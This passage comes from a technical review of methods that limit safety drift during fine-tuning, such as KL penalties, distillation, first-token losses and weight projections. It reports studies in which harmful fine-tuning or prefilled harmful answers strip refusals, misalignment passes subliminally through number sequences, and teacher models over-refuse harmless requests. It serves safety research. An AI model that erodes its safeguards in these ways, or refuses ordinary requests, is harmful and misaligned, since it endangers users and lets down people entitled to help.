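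| Version | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| SFT on safe demonstrations | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The second row is essentially the teacher. The student was safer than the teacher and refused fewer harmless requests. Training used only harmful requests, so little in it taught the student to copy the teacher's excessive refusals on other requests. The choice of prompts therefore limited what the student learned from the teacher, an effect that can't be seen from the KL to the teacher alone.

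*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) relies on such limits even more heavily. Its teacher is the starting model with a vector added to its internal activations that makes it refuse everything, including harmless requests. On harmless prompts this teacher is very far from the starting model, so matching it everywhere would ruin the student. *SafeSteer* therefore trains on only 100 harmful prompts and sums the reverse KL over only 50 tokens that are typical of refusals. This partial sum is no longer a KL divergence, and it is lowest when the student gives each of those tokens about 37% (1/e) of the teacher's probability, so even perfect training would not make the student match the teacher.

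For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and general ability hardly changed, at 69.2% compared with 68.9%. The success rate fell much less for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 3.75% to 3.54%.

### Passing safety to another model

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a teacher can pass on safety that survives later fine-tuning. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned from pretraining text that its developers had rewritten to be safer. The students had ordinary pretraining, and during distillation they also trained on instruction data, some of it about safety, to preserve their general ability. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned each finished model on grade-school mathematics and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after this fine-tuning. The first four rows use the same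 1.7-billion-parameter student.

| Safety training | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Distillation, post-trained teacher, student's responses | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Distillation, safety-pretrained teacher, teacher's responses | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Distillation, safety-pretrained teacher, student's responses | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| The safety-pretrained model itself, after safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% |

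All the students looked safe before they were fine-tuned on mathematics, but only some stayed safe afterward. Shang and colleagues conclude that the transfer needs both a safety-pretrained teacher and student-written responses. However, the third and fourth rows also differ in the direction of KL, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

The student's general ability averaged 48.2%, compared with 27.4% for the safety-pretrained model, so it acquired much of the teacher's safety without its weaknesses. Two larger Llama students benefited less. For the 8-billion-parameter student, 11.9% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training.

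The protection was limited when 10% of the later training data was harmful: 51.0% of harmful requests in a separate test succeeded, compared with 57.4% for ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the advantage disappeared, while the safety-pretrained model remained much safer. Only one such teacher was available to test.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn unintended habits from its teacher. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when their prompts included no source text, because the teachers' prompts had included one. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this.

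Some traits pass from teacher to student without any visible sign in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in "Subliminal Learning" (2025). They told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. They also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

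The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student start at weights θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. By Springer and colleagues' approximation, the KL between them is about ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, with F the Fisher information matrix. One step of gradient descent moves the student's weights by ηFΔ, and the overlap of that step with Δ is

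η · ΔᵀFΔ,

which is never negative. Matching the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student partly along the teacher's own change, or at right angles to it, but never against it. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for a single small step. It gives the direction of the movement but not its size, so it can't predict how strongly a trait will pass. A student with different starting weights has no such relationship to Δ.

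Safety passed from SafeLM to Llama students, which did not share its weights, because the training text and the teacher's probabilities concerned safety directly. Subliminal learning needs no such text, so filtering the examples for harmful content may not stop it. Self-distillation and distillation from a model's earlier checkpoints both use a teacher that shares the student's origins, so a developer using either method needs to test the teacher's behavior as well as inspect its text.

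## Explicit and implicit limits compared on safety

Penalties, a model's own samples, small steps, familiar examples and a nearby teacher can each keep a model close to its starting point. People who say that a limit written into the training procedure is safer than an implicit one may mean that implicit limits are weaker, allowing more harmful drift for the same gain on the new task. They may also mean that implicit limits are less predictable, either because results vary more across random seeds, models and datasets or because developers can't foresee a failure from what they measure during training.

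A limit can have one of these properties without the other. Early stopping prevented emergent misalignment with only minor drawbacks in several of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, but the last safe step varied widely, even between seeds of the same model. Including a reference model in the loss doesn't guarantee either property, since refusals fell sharply under DPO in Razin and colleagues' experiments. A fair test of a limit's strength also requires runs that learned the task equally well, which many comparisons lack.

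### A KL penalty against selected data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of limit in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful work in each of four areas (code, law, medicine and security). They then asked each model 24 general questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also used held-out questions from the training area to measure how well the model had learned the narrow task.

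The explicit limit was a KL penalty with coefficient λ, added to the fine-tuning loss and computed on the training examples. The implicit limit was harmless examples mixed into the dataset, equal to 5% of its size. The team chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals because they had made the trained models less coherent. The misaligned models came from the other three areas, so choosing the examples didn't require a model already trained on the dataset in question.

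Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage in the training area.

| Training data | No limit | KL, λ = 0.03 | KL, λ = 0.1 | 5% selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0, 51.6 | 0.5, 50.2 | 0.4, 25.7 | 0.3, 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3, 22.7 | 18.4, 19.6 | 2.2, 8.7 | 0.8, 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8, 51.7 | 10.3, 52.5 | 1.6, 35.8 | 1.5, 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3, 16.8 | 13.8, 15.1 | 2.0, 6.6 | 1.3, 18.2 |

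At λ = 0.1, the penalty reduced broad misalignment almost as much as the selected data did, but it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow task. λ = 0.03 allows a fairer comparison because the model learned the task nearly as well as with no limit. In this comparison, the explicit limit was weaker, with broad misalignment far higher under the penalty than with the selected data on every dataset except code.

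The "gain" here is skill at giving bad advice, which most developers would not want a model to have. Kaczér and colleagues count it as a gain because a limit that blocks narrow bad habits may block legitimate learning too. The penalty also produced fewer incoherent answers to general questions, at most 2.3% at λ = 0.1, compared with 11–15% with the selected data.

Most of the scores come from single runs. For the legal data at λ = 0.1, the paper reports 2.2% in its main results and 3.0% in its sweep of coefficients, so a one-point difference means little. The ranking changed with model size. With the same settings on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the penalty left 2.5% broad misalignment on medical data and the selected examples left 7.9%, while on legal data the figures were 5.8% and 4.0%. Raising the share of selected data to 20% lowered the medical figure from 7.9% to 1.2%. For either limit, a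 developer could not have relied on a setting tuned on the smaller model when training the larger one.

### What the penalty blocks

The same team tested whether the limits interfere with harmless learning. One task was arithmetic with redefined operators. In the simplest of its three altered versions, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three versions, and fine-tuning with selected data did about as well. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, the model scored 0–1%, no better than before training.

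Yet the penalty didn't reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% without the penalty and to 44.6% with it. Both tasks were new to the model, so a developer can't predict from novelty alone which tasks the penalty will block. A plausible explanation is that the arithmetic contradicts answers the model already gives with confidence, while Faroese mostly adds new information. The team computed the penalty on the training examples themselves, so it discouraged learning the task as well as any spillover into other behavior.

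Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics gave a milder result. Averaged over three seeds, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, it fell to 61%.

Other limits in the study were less reliable. An explicit penalty on the squared distance between the trained and original models' internal activations had almost no effect. It left 26.8% misalignment on legal data, and changing its coefficient a hundredfold made no clear difference. Preventive steering, an implicit method, adds a direction associated with evil behavior to the activations during training, so that training doesn't have to move the weights that way. It left only 1.0% misalignment on legal data, but at the same strength it cut mathematics accuracy to 38% in the reinforcement-learning test. Both kinds of limit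 can therefore fail unexpectedly when the setting changes.

### When the penalty is removed

A penalty acts only while it is part of the training. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that a very small amount of training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to broad misalignment being more stable than a bad habit confined to one subject and requiring a smaller change in the weights. If so, ordinary training tends to undo the penalty's effect once the penalty is removed.

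This matters most when someone else can continue the training, as with open weights. But implicit limits can also stop working. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of harmless fine-tuning undid most of the effect of earlier training on refusals.

### Penalties on the first tokens

A KL penalty usually treats every token alike, although some matter much more for refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that aligned models differ from their pretrained versions mainly in how they begin a response to a harmful request. The pretrained Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6% of harmful requests, but with only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

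Fine-tuning can quickly undo a chat model's safety training. When researchers trained one chat model on 100 harmful examples, its harm rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original was largest at the first few tokens.

They therefore proposed a fine-tuning loss that restrains those tokens most:

−Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log-ratio of token t ).

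The reference is the original aligned model, and β_t sets the strength at position t. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

2σ( −β_t · log-ratio of token t ),

which is 1 at the start of training. Once a token's log-ratio reaches 2 nats, the multiplier is 0.04 where β_t is 2, but still 0.90 where β_t is 0.1. The model can then go on learning the later tokens while the early ones hardly move.

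With this loss, Llama's harm rate after training on the 100 harmful examples averaged 4.6% over three runs instead of 88.9%, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's averaged 1.9% instead of 81.6%. In most cases, performance on ordinary tasks was only slightly lower, though Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

The loss is an explicit limit but sets no maximum distance from the reference model. Its multiplier never reaches zero, so a long enough run can still shift the probabilities of the early tokens, just as long DPO training keeps widening the margin. The loss also preserves a weakness of the reference model. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Staying close to that model does not fix this, but additional training on harmful answers that break off into refusals reduced the rate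 to 2.8%.

### Newer tests of explicit limits

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested the first-token loss on newer models, along with two limits on weight changes. Safe LoRA projects a low-rank update onto a subspace derived from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. AsFT uses a similar difference to penalize updates in unsafe directions. Their own method, PACT, penalizes changes to a small set of tokens. They trained each model on 4,500 examples of an ordinary task and 500 harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful StrongREJECT requests that succeeded after training.

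| Model and task | No limit | First-token loss | Safe LoRA | AsFT | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 71.3 | 10.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 92.7 | 15.9 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 81.5 | 61.3 | 0.3 | 97.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 63.3 | 13.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 89.5 | 26.5 | 67.4 | 88.5 | 12.1 |

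All four limits are explicit, yet the results for Safe LoRA and AsFT range from nearly complete protection to none. A model could also do well on one safety benchmark and badly on another. The Qwen model trained on mathematics with the first-token loss complied with 10.9% of requests on StrongREJECT but 80% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Its mathematics accuracy was 56.0%, about the same as before training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.7%. The comparison may favor PACT, since its designers ran the competing methods, but the variation among the other methods is too large to ignore.

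PACT finds the 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "Such", whose probabilities on harmful prompts rise most between a pretrained model and its aligned version. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities for those tokens close to targets based on the reference. Wang and colleagues built up the method in stages on a news-classification task. With no limit, 83.7% of harmful requests succeeded. An ordinary KL penalty over the whole vocabulary reduced that to 36.7%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens reduced it to 25.9%, and giving more weight to the most important of them reduced it to 18.9%.

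The largest remaining improvement, to 6.7%, came from changing the text given to the reference model. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference predicts each token from the harmful text before it. It then gives high probability to more harmful text, so matching its predictions protects very little. Cohen and colleagues' silent agent exploited the same property. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the reference makes without the prompt. A small KL on harmful training text is weak evidence that the model would still refuse at the beginning of an answer.

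### The geometry of alignment collapse

Springer and colleagues offer a reason to distrust limits on weights in particular. It is tempting to think that unrelated training should leave refusals alone, because a random direction in a very large space is almost at right angles to any small set of directions. If refusals depend on 1,000 directions out of a billion, a random update has on average one-millionth of its squared length along them. Their argument is that real updates don't stay at right angles. It has three premises:

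- A safety skill is sensitive to only a few directions of weight change, but very sensitive to those.
- The fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly at right angles to them.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward them.

If g is the gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights have moved after a short time t by about

−t · g + (t²/2) · H g.

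The second term can move weights in the sensitive directions even though the first term avoids them. In a made-up example, the loss is −x + 0.1·x·z, where x is a weight the task uses, z is a weight that refusals depend on, and both start at zero. At first the gradient moves only x, so inspecting the first update would reveal no problem. Once x has changed, the gradient for z is no longer zero, and after time t, z is about −0.05t². If the Fisher value for z is 1,000, the KL divergence on harmful prompts is 500z², which is 0.000125 nats at t = 0.1 and 1.25 nats at t = 1.

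To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, from dialogue summaries to openly harmful answers. They computed an overlap score, which measures how far each finished weight change lies along the directions that matter for safe responses. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones with one exception, a set of 100 harmless-looking examples that did serious damage. When they trained low-rank adapters instead, the score showed no clear relation to harm. The score can detect damage without a behavioral test, but it cannot forecast damage before training because it is computed from the finished weight change.

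These tests do not establish the third premise, which is central to the argument, because they did not measure how strongly curvature turns the path. The data also do not show that degradation is inevitable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after low-rank training on either dialogue summaries or 100 mathematics problems. Qwen's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63 after the same training on those mathematics problems.

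The argument is stronger against some weight limits than others. A cap on total weight distance does not specifically protect refusals. Checking that the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions fails for the reason shown in the example. But removing the sensitive part of every update keeps z at zero for the whole run, and the theorem describes training without this constraint. A fixed projection would fail if the sensitive directions rotated as the weights changed. Springer and colleagues expect them to rotate, but in their analysis the rotation is only a small correction early in training.

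### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use a fixed projection of this kind and add a second constraint. They start from a single layer with weights W and input activations h. Apart from a scaling factor, the change in the layer's output is approximately

W · (change in h) + (change in W) · h.

They argue that limiting the weights leaves the first term free, and that limiting the activations on known prompts leaves the second term free on new ones. The first claim applies to methods that constrain only some of the weights, including this one, whose projection covers one matrix in each layer it protects. It does not apply to a tight limit on all the weights, which would also limit the activations, because a layer's inputs for a given prompt can change only if weights in earlier layers change.

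The method records the inputs that reach each of these matrices while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts. It then removes from every update the part that would change the matrix's output on those inputs. For the activations, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A penalty keeps the features linked to refusal near their original values on a fresh sample of harmful prompts for each training batch.

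Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sentiment, news and mathematics tasks. For Llama-3-8B, the average share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts fell from 66.0% with neither constraint to 9.8% with both, while task accuracy stayed about the same. For Mistral-7B, the share fell less, from 64.5% to 24.2%. Either constraint alone also helped, but using both worked best on all four models.

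Even so, models trained with both explicit constraints still needed an implicit limit, a low learning rate. As the learning rate rose to 10⁻⁴, the share of unsafe responses climbed from 35% to 68% with both constraints, compared with a rise from 53% to 80% under ordinary fine-tuning. The tests used openly harmful prompts, so they don't show how the models would respond to more sophisticated jailbreaks.

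### Looking for a warning

A limit becomes more predictable if developers can detect trouble with some measurement before releasing the model. Training loss is one candidate, since emergent misalignment generally grew as the loss fell in Zhang and colleagues' runs. But the loss also falls as the model learns its task, so developers who used it as a warning could respond only by teaching the model less of the task.

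Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would draw bad answers. Their predictor used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning and explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterward. They had to fit it to scores from an already misaligned model, so it could help a developer choose test questions for similar runs but not decide when to stop a new run.

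KL divergence from the starting model is a more direct measurement, and a developer can track it in any kind of training. Before the run, the starting model writes responses to a fixed set of prompts. The average rise in loss on those responses at each checkpoint estimates the forward KL. If the estimate passes a threshold, the developer stops training and returns to the last checkpoint below it. This turns the number of training steps from an implicit limit into an explicit one, because it now depends on a measured distance. A higher reward can offset a penalty for moving further from the starting model, but it doesn't change the threshold.

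### Which prompts to measure on

KL from the reference model is informative about safety only when it is measured on the right prompts. Springer and colleagues prove that if the starting model already has a safety skill exactly right, the loss of that skill equals the forward KL on the skill's own prompts. To protect refusals, a developer therefore has to measure KL on harmful requests, because KL on the fine-tuning data mostly reflects the model learning the task. To check for emergent misalignment, the developer needs open-ended questions, including some that resemble the training data in format or topic, since Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when such cues were present. Each type of prompt also needs its own threshold, because an average can hide a complete collapse on a few prompts.

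Choosing the threshold is harder, because one strict enough to rule out frequent harm can also stop a run over harmless rewording. Tiny shifts per token add up over a long refusal. Measuring only the first five tokens would reduce these false alarms, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest it would still catch most lost refusals, but it would miss a response that opens with an apology and then complies.

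The checks also have to be frequent. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples, it went from safe to mostly compliant in four steps, so anyone checking every ten steps would have found the change too late to do more than discard the run.

A KL threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Chen and colleagues found that a larger KL did not always mean a larger loss of earlier ability, and the same may be true of safety. Schreiber and Goldstein identified their safe stopping points by testing behavior rather than by measuring KL, so their results don't show whether one KL threshold would have worked for all the runs. Until someone tests that, a developer has to calibrate the threshold for each model by checking how it responds to harmful requests.
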